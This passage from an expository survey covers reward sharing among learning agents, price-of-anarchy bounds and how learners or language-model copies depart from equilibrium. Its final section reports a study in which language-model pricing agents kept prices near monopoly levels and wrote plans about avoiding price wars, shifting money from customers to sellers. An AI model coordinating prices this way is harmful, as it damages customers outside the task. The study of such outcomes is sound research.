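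Ordinary reinforcement learners have trouble learning when to give rewards to other agents. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that a gift reduces the giver's reward in the current episode but changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes. Their method, LIO, therefore trains a separate network that sets gifts for the other agents' actions. The recipients update their policies on their own rewards plus these gifts. The agents then play another episode, and each giver adjusts its gifts in the direction that raises its own reward from the game.

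In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating becomes the better choice once a player receives over 1 point more reward from the other player for cooperating than for defecting. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients reach mutual cooperation. When they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself.

When one agent rewards another, LIO adds the amount to the recipient's reward but does not subtract it from the reward that trains the giver's policy, so the agents are creating reward. LIO penalizes the giver for the amount only when training the network that sets it, with a weight of 1 in one game, 0.0001 in another and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma.

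Fixed social preferences also create reward, but only in the agent's objective. A designer can make an agent value the rewards of others or dislike inequality, and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) lists several such schemes. Gemp and colleagues object that work on LIO and on social preferences does not explain where the extra reward would come from. Its source hardly matters in a simulation, but it does matter if the rewards stand for money.

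Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents agree on contracts under which they pay each other depending on what they do. They proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and everyone observes the full state of the game. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards.) However, such contracts may have to specify payments for a great many situations.

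Trading shares in future rewards avoids this. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tried several forms of sharing in the prisoner's dilemma. When pooling rewards required both agents to agree, they learned not to share, and defected. Agents that could swap 50% stakes in each other's rewards learned to cooperate, though slowly and after drifting towards defection. When agents traded in steps of 10%, keeping about 40% of their own rewards seemed enough to stop them from defecting.

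### How much an agent can keep

Those agents could have kept more of their own rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023; journal version 2024), Willis, Du and colleagues calculate the most that agents can keep while still resolving the dilemma. Before the game, the agents sign a binding contract to hand over fixed proportions of whatever they earn. As in D3C, the share each agent keeps and the shares it gives away add up to 1, so the total reward stays the same.

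Here, a game in which every agent either cooperates or defects is a social dilemma if cooperating always raises the total reward, an agent gets more by defecting in at least some situations, and every agent prefers that all cooperate rather than all defect. A contract resolves the dilemma if it makes cooperation dominant for every agent, meaning best whatever the others do.

The *symmetrical self-interest level* is the largest fraction s of its own reward that every agent can keep, dividing the rest equally among the others, while cooperation is dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's reward after the exchange is:

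| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 | 0s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 3s |
| Defect | 3s + 0(1 − s) = 3s | s + (1 − s) = 1 |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 3s in the left column and 3 − 3s ≥ 1 in the right one, and both conditions give s ≤ 2/3. A player that keeps exactly two thirds is indifferent, and one that keeps less strictly prefers to cooperate. With steps of 10%, the agents of Kölle and colleagues could therefore have kept up to 60%.

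Adding the same constant to every payoff changes the price of anarchy but not the self-interest level. Adding 100, for example, lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 102/101, or about 1.01, but each player can still keep two thirds of its own reward.

Every social dilemma has such a level, and with n agents it is at least 1/n. If every agent keeps 1/n of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, each receives the group's average reward, which cooperation always raises.

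Larger groups usually need more sharing. Suppose a cooperator's 2 points are split among all n − 1 other players. Cooperating still costs it 1 point, of which it would have kept s. In return it receives a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of the 2 points it gives away. Cooperation is dominant if

s ≤ 2(1 − s)/(n − 1), or s ≤ 2/(n + 1).

Each player can keep at most 50% in a group of three, 18% in a group of ten and 2% in a group of a hundred.

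Equal division can be wasteful because it sends reward to agents that have little influence on the giver. Willis and colleagues therefore let each agent choose how much to give to each of the others. They define the *general self-interest level* as the largest fraction of its reward that every agent can be sure of keeping under the best such arrangement. The table applies their formulas to the same dilemma, with each player choosing one action and using it with everyone it plays.

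| Whom each player's action affects | Equal division, 10 players | Free choice, 10 players | Free choice, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the next player on a ring | 18% | 67% | 67% |
| Everyone, at stakes that halve with each step around a circle | 18% | 34% | 33% |
| Everyone, at equal stakes | 18% | 18% | 2% |
| A central player, who plays all the others | 18% | 18% | 2% |

On the ring, each player gives a third of its reward to the one player whose cooperation it needs, whatever the size of the group. In a large circle, each player keeps a third of its reward and gives a third to each immediate neighbour. More distant players also affect its reward, but their own neighbours already give them enough reason to cooperate. Being free to choose how to share rewards doesn't help when one central player has to persuade everyone else, or when influence is spread evenly.

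The four-driver Braess network also becomes a social dilemma if each driver is assigned one of the old routes and can choose only between that and the shortcut. With equal division, each driver must again pass on at least 9/13 of their own delay, keeping at most 4/13, about 31%. If drivers share only with the two assigned to the other old route, whose switching to the shortcut would delay them, each can keep 40%.

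For less regular games, Willis and colleagues find the best arrangement by linear programming, which optimizes a quantity under linear constraints. The program maximizes the smallest fraction of its own reward that any agent keeps. It requires that, after the transfers, no agent gain by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the others do. Checking this takes n·2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons for n agents, or over a million for 17. On a laptop, the program took 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17, with the time roughly tripling for each agent added.

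### Their case against D3C

Willis and colleagues criticise D3C for aiming at a low price of anarchy. They note that D3C agents did not always earn as much as fully cooperative learners in the reinforcement-learning games, and attribute this to a trade-off between reducing the group's loss and limiting how much agents share. That explanation is doubtful, because Gemp and colleagues had set the penalty on sharing to zero or nearly zero. Noisy updates, or weights that stop changing too early, are more likely causes.

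Another objection is that agents can fail even when the price of anarchy is 1. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. According to Willis and colleagues, the price of anarchy in this game is 1, but both actions are reasonable, so the agents may choose differently.

That figure is correct only if agents don't randomize. If both toss a coin, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and each gets ½ on average. The usual definition includes this equilibrium, which makes the price of anarchy 2, so the ratio reflects the risk of a mismatch. The same paper mentions the coin-toss equilibrium when it discusses other definitions of a social dilemma. Reward contracts can't solve the problem either. Both agents always earn the same amount, so no way of dividing the rewards can make the same action dominant for both.

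Learning agents can usually coordinate by themselves. Each agent's gradient points towards the action that the other currently favours. If agent 1 chooses the first action 80% of the time and agent 2 chooses it 40% of the time, agent 2 moves towards that action faster than agent 1 moves away, and both end up choosing it. They reach the coin toss only if their probabilities of choosing the first action add up to exactly 100%. The objection is stronger when the equilibria differ in value, as in the game with successful combinations worth 1 and ¾, where D3C has nothing to correct.

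It also has more force in a three-player game that Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison. The total reward is highest, at 7, when exactly one player defects, compared with 6 if nobody does. Equal sharing can make all three of these outcomes equilibria, one for each possible defector, but the players are in identical positions and can't tell who should defect. An unequal contract names the defector in advance. Each player keeps 3/11 of its own reward, and the defector gives the rest of its 4 points to the two cooperators. The defector ends up with about 1.1 points and the cooperators with about 3 each.

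### Finding the right share without knowing the game

Writing such a contract requires knowing the payoff table. Gemp and colleagues designed D3C for agents in an unknown environment, which may or may not contain a dilemma. They are interested in rich games where it is hard to say which behaviour counts as cooperation. D3C agents can start sharing rewards before anyone has analysed the game, which is the best reply to the criticism.

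In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, D3C can find the two-thirds threshold on its own. Each agent's strategy is its probability of cooperating, and both start by keeping 99% of their rewards. At first both cooperate less and less, so their rewards fall and each gives more of its reward to the other. Once each gives away more than a third, its gradient points towards cooperation. Rewards then rise, and with ε = 0 the weights stop changing. The weights must change quickly enough for this to work, because they also stop changing once cooperation has disappeared.

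Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the symmetrical level through training, which removed the need for a payoff table. They first trained agents to be selfish, then gradually lowered the fraction of its reward that each agent kept, training further at each step. Their estimate is the largest fraction at which the total reward was not significantly worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish behaviour makes the test harder, because the agents have to get out of a bad equilibrium.

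In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that die out when the last apple is gone. The average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the estimated level lies between these percentages. In Clean Up, a seven-agent relative of the Cleanup game used to test D3C, the estimated level is between 25% and 29%. Equal sharing would leave each agent only 14%. In both games, agents trained at the estimated level also did better than agents trained on the team's total reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents can more easily learn which of their actions lead to reward when they keep more of their own rewards.

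A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. The total reward was highest when one of the five agents defected, and sharing rewards slightly lowered it. Some agents had earned little because they had learned poorly. Eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone makes more of them grow, which would have increased even a selfish agent's reward, but that reward came too late for the learning algorithm to associate it with eating them.

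These estimates describe what the learners achieved, which may be far from the social optimum. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared rewards together collected fewer apples than a single trained agent alone. If they shared everything equally, all seven would have gained if only one of them had harvested.

The method also requires a lot of training. The first phase adds agents one at a time, and the second trains them with shared rewards for nine more rounds. Each stage of both phases lasts 18 million steps, and in the sharing rounds all agents must use the same fraction at the same time. D3C adjusts each agent's weights in a single run and can send different amounts to different agents. Willis and colleagues did not run D3C for comparison, so their experiments do not show which method achieves higher welfare.

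### Commitment and the incentive to join

Agents only have to agree to a reward contract once. They can then act selfishly, because cooperating is now in their own interest. But something has to enforce the contract. Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, smart contracts on a blockchain, or programs that play on the agents' behalf and can inspect one another. D3C agents don't sign anything in advance, but they have to keep broadcasting their true rewards and training on the mixed rewards for as long as they learn. This lets their shares change when the environment does, whereas a fixed contract may stop working.

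In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have good reason to sign the contract, since each gets 2 instead of 1. The gains can be harder to divide when players are unequal. In one example from Willis and colleagues, mutual cooperation earns one player 9 and the other 3, and the contract leaves each with 6. Mutual defection would give them 3 and 1, so both are better off with the contract, but the first player could reasonably ask for more.

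Signing may also be irrational for an agent that expects the others to cooperate anyway. In the game of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Willis and colleagues point out that a player who expects to be the only defector would lose a point by signing.

With three or more players, a player can gain by staying out of an agreement, even in a prisoner's dilemma. In one three-player version, everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. If one player refuses to sign a contract, the other two can still raise their rewards from 1 to 1.5 by signing one with each other and cooperating, but the outsider then gets 4, so each player would like to be the one who refuses. A contract can prevent this if it takes effect only when all three sign. D3C has no such condition, so if two players use it and learn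 to cooperate, a third who always defects also gets 4.

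## Whether learning agents settle where the bound assumes, 2020 to 2026

The price of anarchy can be wrong in either direction as a forecast of how learners will do. Learners may move away from the bad equilibrium that determines the ratio, which makes the ratio too pessimistic. They may also oscillate around a good equilibrium and lose far more than the ratio allows. Piliouras and colleagues documented both errors in July 2026.

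### Equilibria that learners leave

The three-driver network with a price of anarchy of 5/2 is an example of the first error. When all three drivers take their detours, each would need just as long on the short route, but this tie holds only if the other two drivers *never* use their short routes. Let q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that drivers 2 and 3 take theirs. Driver 1's average times are then

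detour: 5 + q₂
short route: 5 − q₂ − 2q₃.

For driver 1, the short route is quicker by 2(q₂ + q₃) minutes, where q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities that the other two drivers take it. If they each take it 5% of the time, driver 1 saves 0.2 minutes by taking it too. Every driver who shifts towards the short route makes it more attractive to the others, so gradient learners keep shifting towards it until they reach the social optimum, where each trip takes 2 minutes.

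The game's potential, which falls whenever a driver makes an improving switch, shows the same thing. Here it is

12 − 2(q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃).

The bad equilibrium has a potential of 12, the highest possible value, and the optimum has 6, the lowest. Learners that start anywhere else and always move to a lower potential cannot reach the bad equilibrium.

Making each short route a hundredth of a minute longer breaks the tie but hardly changes the result. Gradient learners then return to the detours only if q₁ + q₂ + q₃ is below 0.0075. Fewer than one in ten million random starts meet that condition.

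Equilibria in which agents randomize are usually unstable too. In the two-link game, if the agents use link 1 with probabilities ½ + d₁ and ½ + d₂, each has an average delay of 1.5 + 2d₁d₂. Learners nearly always move away from the 50-50 equilibrium, as they do in the game that rewards matching, but here they end up on separate links.

Piliouras and colleagues proved this for potential games in general, except in degenerate cases. An agent's average loss is linear in its own probabilities, so the potential has no curvature when only one probability changes. The curvatures in all independent directions therefore add up to zero, so unless the potential is flat, it must curve downwards in at least one direction.

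The classical bound is still correct, because it covers every starting point, including drivers who all take the detour out of habit. Some bad equilibria are also stable, such as the one in the Braess network, where learners end up on the shortcut. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each lose 1 at one equilibrium, 2 at another and 3 under any other combination of choices. Learners that start from random probabilities and steadily shift towards whatever does better than average reach the worse equilibrium about 26% of the time. Their average loss is 1.26 times the optimum, compared with 2 times at the worst equilibrium without randomizing.

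### Drivers who overreact

The second error can occur even where the price of anarchy is 1. Suppose many tiny drivers choose each day between two identical roads, and a road takes xᵖ hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. An even split is both the only equilibrium and the optimum. The drivers follow *multiplicative weights*, a standard learning rule that lowers the weight of each road according to its latest delay. If the share of traffic on road 1 is x today, tomorrow it is

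x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a[xᵖ − (1 − x)ᵖ])),

where a measures how strongly drivers react. The table follows the traffic for p = 1, starting with 60% on road 1.

| Reaction a | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | In the long run | Average loss relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Even split | 1.00 |
| 5 | 60% | 36% | 70% | 24% | Alternates between 14% and 86% | 1.50 |
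| 8 | 60% | 23% | 96% | 1% | Alternates between 2% and 98% | 1.92 |

Near the even split, each day multiplies a small imbalance by 1 − ap/2ᵖ. If a is greater than 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, this factor is below −1, so the imbalance changes sides every day and grows. Piliouras and colleagues proved that almost every starting split then leads to the same two-day cycle. As a increases, nearly all the traffic ends up on one road each day. The trip then takes about an hour instead of (½)ᵖ hours, so the ratio approaches 2ᵖ.

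By contrast, the price of anarchy with tiny drivers grows only on the order of p/ln p. The exact worst case is a network with one road that always takes an hour and another that takes xᵖ hours.

| Degree p | Highest price of anarchy | Limit for the two-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.51 | 1,024 |

Chotibut and co-authors had shown in 2020 that multiplicative weights can also make routing games chaotic, as Piliouras and colleagues recount. The 2026 paper adds an example with ordinary gradient descent and two different roads. Road 2 always takes 2/3 of an hour. Road 1 takes (2/3)x hours until 70% of the traffic uses it, after which its delay rises steeply. With a step size of 1, the traffic can repeat every three days:

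| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic on road 1 | 10% | 70% | 90% | 57% |
| Hours on road 1 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.67 |
| Hours on road 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hours for the average driver | 0.61 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.84 |

By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a continuous rule with a three-day cycle also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points from which the traffic never settles into any cycle. The average travel time is 0.50 hours at the social optimum and 0.67 hours at equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1.33. In the three-day cycle, the ratio to the social optimum is 1.68.

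The table also shows that the no-regret guarantee does not apply to these drivers, because it requires average regret to tend to zero and theirs does not. A driver who always took the same road, whichever it was, would average 0.67 hours. Drivers overall average 0.84 hours, so their average regret is 0.17 hours a day, and it never shrinks.

### What smaller steps cost

Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule only if its steps become small enough. With two roads and delays between 0 and 1, the standard bound on average regret after T days is

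(ln 2)/(aT) + a/8.

With a = 8, the second term is 1, as large as the longest possible delay, so the bound is useless. Smaller steps lower this term but take longer to bring down the first one. Suppose drivers want a guarantee that their regret is at most a tenth of the equilibrium delay. For p = 1, they need a = 0.2 and 139 days. For p = 4, the equilibrium delay is only 1/16 of an hour, and they need a = 0.025 and about 8,900 days. With these step sizes, a small imbalance between the two roads halves in about a week for p = 1 but takes about 110 days for p = 4. In general, the time needed for the guarantee grows as m²ᵖ with m roads, which is 4ᵖ with two.

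One defence of the classical view is that the slow guarantee covers any sequence of delays, even a malicious one, and that this particular game allows much larger steps. With a = 2ᵖ/p, drivers correct a small imbalance almost completely in one day. Piliouras and colleagues concede that a designer who knew the whole network could choose this value, but object that ordinary drivers know neither p nor the total traffic, and react to the minutes they lose. If their reaction per minute stays the same, a grows with the pth power of the number of drivers. The best value of a is half the largest stable one, so for p = 4, drivers who start at the best value reach the point of instability when traffic grows by 19%.

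Steps that shrink over time eventually become small enough, but if they shrink as 1/√t and start at 100 times the stable size, the swings can last for 10,000 days. The objection is weaker for artificial agents whose designer sets the learning rate and can reduce it when their losses start to swing.

### Delays with a negative intercept

The bound of 5/2 for affine delays an + b assumes that neither a nor b is negative. Some realistic delays violate this. Piliouras and colleagues describe a machine that needs 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it has to cool down between tasks. Its delay for n tasks is 2n − 1 seconds, which is positive and increasing for all n ≥ 1, although b is −1. Curves fitted to traffic data can also have negative coefficients.

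If b can be negative, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Suppose each link in the two-link game costs 0.01 for a lone agent and 0.1 for each of two agents, so the cost per agent is 0.09n − 0.08 when n agents use the link. Agents that choose links by coin toss each incur an average cost of 0.055, which is 5.5 times the optimum. If the two costs are 0.0001 and 0.01 instead, the ratio is 50.5.

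Learners would leave this equilibrium, but the problem also arises at stable ones. The game with losses of 1 and 2 at its two equilibria has negative intercepts too, and replacing the 2 with a larger number w gives a ratio of w. Learners that start at random still lose less than twice the optimum on average, however large w is. But subtracting almost 1 from every loss makes even this average ratio arbitrarily large without changing how the learners behave.

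The better defence of the assumption is that a worst case always refers to a particular set of delay functions, and for this set it is unlimited. The usual defence, that an empty road cannot have a negative delay, is weak when every road in use has at least one driver. If the losses are real, agents who toss coins lose 5.5 times as much as they need to. It is therefore worth checking the sign of b before applying the figure of 5/2 to a fitted curve.

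### No regret about a pointless stop

Agents can also satisfy the no-regret condition while in every round playing a *strictly dominated* strategy, one that is always worse than some alternative. Suppose the two-link game also lets each agent make a pointless stop that costs 0.4. The agents use different links, swap links every round, and always make the stop, so each loses 1.4 per round. An agent that stayed on one link and skipped the stop would meet the other agent half the time and lose 1.5 on average. Neither agent therefore has any regret, although skipping the stop would have saved it 0.4 in every round, whatever the other did.

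Piliouras and colleagues built a learning rule in which each agent follows a stored schedule as long as it observes the losses it expects. If it observes any other losses, it switches permanently to a standard no-regret rule, so its regret stays low against any opponent.

The welfare guarantee still holds in this example. The agents lose 2.8 in total, less than the limit of 3 for no-regret play in the two-link game. The rule is contrived, and the paper calls such algorithms "adversarially selected". Under multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on making the stop falls by about 4% per round relative to the weight on skipping it, and is below 2% after 100 rounds.

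A stronger condition, no *swap regret*, also excludes such behaviour. An agent meets it if it would not have gained by replacing any of its strategies with another every time it used that strategy. An agent that keeps making the stop does not meet this condition.

Piliouras and colleagues showed that agents may never settle, even when their average swap regret falls as fast as 1/T. In their game with six agents and two strategies each, the agents' probabilities can move chaotically forever. The chaos requires two groups of three agents to start in exactly matching positions. In simulations with mismatches of about one part in 100,000, it gave way to repeating cycles, and different mismatches led to different cycles.

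### The price of learning

If learners spend a long time away from equilibrium, or never reach one, it makes sense to measure their losses along the way. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, define the *price of learning* at time t as

(expected total loss with the agents' strategies at time t) / (total loss at the social optimum).

This measure equals the price of anarchy at the worst equilibrium and can be higher or lower elsewhere. It stays high when agents are stuck at a bad equilibrium, whereas the local price of anarchy falls to 1 there. But calculating it requires knowing the optimum, so it is more useful to a researcher running a simulation than to the agents.

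Michailidis and colleagues simulated 200 commuters, half from each of two starting points, over 10,000 rounds and repeated each experiment 40 times. Each commuter kept an estimate of how good each route was, usually took the route with the best estimate and occasionally tried another at random. The learning rate determined how strongly the latest trip changed the estimate. In some experiments all commuters had the same learning rate, while in others the rates averaged 0.2 but one group learned up to five times as fast as the other.

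The first network was a version of Braess's network with two starting points. Opening the free road raises the total loss at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the optimum stays at 300, so the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 1.33. When commuters had equal learning rates, their total loss ended up between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. With unequal rates, the price of learning was about the same, but the faster learners had shorter trips and kept this advantage to the end. The gap was largest when one group learned five times as fast as the other.

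The second network was a simplified Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling to Centraal station from the west and the east. It had three phases, and the price of anarchy was 1 in all of them:

| Phase | Total loss at equilibrium | Gap between the two groups' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line opened in 2018 | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.8 |
| With a hypothetical link from the west to Amstel station | 6,648 | 4.5 |

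In theory, each extension makes the network faster and fairer, but the learners' results were less favourable. In the first two phases, the price of learning eventually returned to 1, but it stayed well above 1 for thousands of rounds when learning rates were most unequal. After the North–South line opened, western commuters ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium if the eastern group learned faster. With the hypothetical link, the price of learning sometimes levelled off above 1, and in several cases the faster learners kept their advantage.

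Michailidis and colleagues treat the learning rate as a stand-in for wealth and access to information. They cite evidence about exploration, that poorer people visit fewer new places and richer people tolerate more risk. But in the simulations both groups explore equally, and only the learning rate differs. The experiments therefore show that unequal learning rates can produce unequal trips, but they don't establish that this happens between rich and poor commuters in Amsterdam. They also show that the ratio can stay the same while one group gains at another's expense.

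### Copies of a language model

Language models can depart from equilibrium without any learning during play. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play a game once, without communicating. Each copy had only the payoffs and the information that the others were running the same model. The study covered 13 models and about 53,000 games. Its scale runs from −1, the worst possible outcome, through 0, the worst symmetric equilibrium (one where all agents use the same strategy), to 1, the social optimum.

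In two-player games, the two hosted commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly always did better than the equilibrium. Gemini reached the optimum in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and games where the players want to match but disagree about how. The prisoner's dilemma used to test content and discontent agents has a welfare of 0.4 at equilibrium and 1 at the optimum, so a score of 0.5 there would mean a welfare of 0.7. The ratio of optimal to achieved welfare would be 1.43, compared with a price of anarchy of 2.5.

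The 11 smaller open-weight models did worst when the players had to choose different actions, with several scoring below −0.5. In the two-link game, a score of −0.5 would mean that the agents use the same link three quarters of the time, which raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.75. Copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice, so they do better when they need to match than when they need to separate. Gradient learners in the two-link game can separate because small differences between them grow from round to round, which can't happen in a single round.

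The gains mostly disappeared in games between teams, with four to six agents in total. Most open-weight models scored below equilibrium in coordination and congestion games when each agent had two actions, and nearly all did in nearly every type of game when each agent had three. The main exception was a game in which each team needed a certain number of agents to choose an action. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two hosted models out of the team games because of cost, so the results do not show how the strongest players would have done.

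These models succeed in the prisoner's dilemma by not playing a best reply, so their scores depend on meeting a copy that does the same. The study did not test them against a different model that might exploit them.

### When agents do well at others' expense

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where higher joint reward, which has counted as success so far, benefits only the agents. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 0.10 per unit. In each period, customers buy 1,000 units from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 0.36, and the sellers split the sales if their prices are equal. A seller can win the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so with the 21 prices allowed in most of the experiments, neither charges more than 0.126 in any equilibrium where both set the same fixed price.

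Most standard learning algorithms ended up near these prices, although those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods. The results for language models depended on how they were connected to the market. Two Gemini 3 Flash agents kept prices high when each saw a full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and named a price every period. Prices fell to the competitive level when the model instead saw a summary of its own results and chose probabilities for the 21 prices every 25 or 50 periods.

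The difference came mainly from the information the models received. In a related market with two differentiated products, prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the excess over the equilibrium price. Agents with the full record often wrote in their plans about avoiding price wars or restoring high prices. Bichler and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

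Hiding information did not always lead to low prices when the two versions met. In one run, an agent with the full record held its price at 0.36, and its rival, which also saw both prices, matched it or charged one step less. In another run, the rival could not see the first agent's price but learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices in that run rose and fell repeatedly, averaging 0.26 over the last 100 periods. Each result comes from a single run, so it does not show how often such pricing occurs.

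Whether the agents did well depends on whose welfare is counted. The gains from trade are always 0.26 per unit, and the price only divides them between sellers and customers. The table gives this division when both sellers use the same version of the model, along with the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare achieved.

| | Sellers' share | Customers' share | Ratio for sellers only | Ratio for everyone |
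|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price record | 85% | 15% | 1.18 | 1 |
| Summary of own results | 5% | 95% | 20 | 1 |

If welfare includes only the sellers, the agents with the full record come close to the maximum and the others fall far short. Having the sellers share rewards or sign a contract to cooperate would raise prices in the same way. If welfare includes the customers too, every outcome in this market is equally efficient, and high prices only move money from customers to sellers.

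In the market with differentiated products, high prices also drive some customers away. Agents with the full record lost 12.9% of the total welfare at equilibrium, compared with 0.8% for agents with summaries, so customers lost more than sellers gained.
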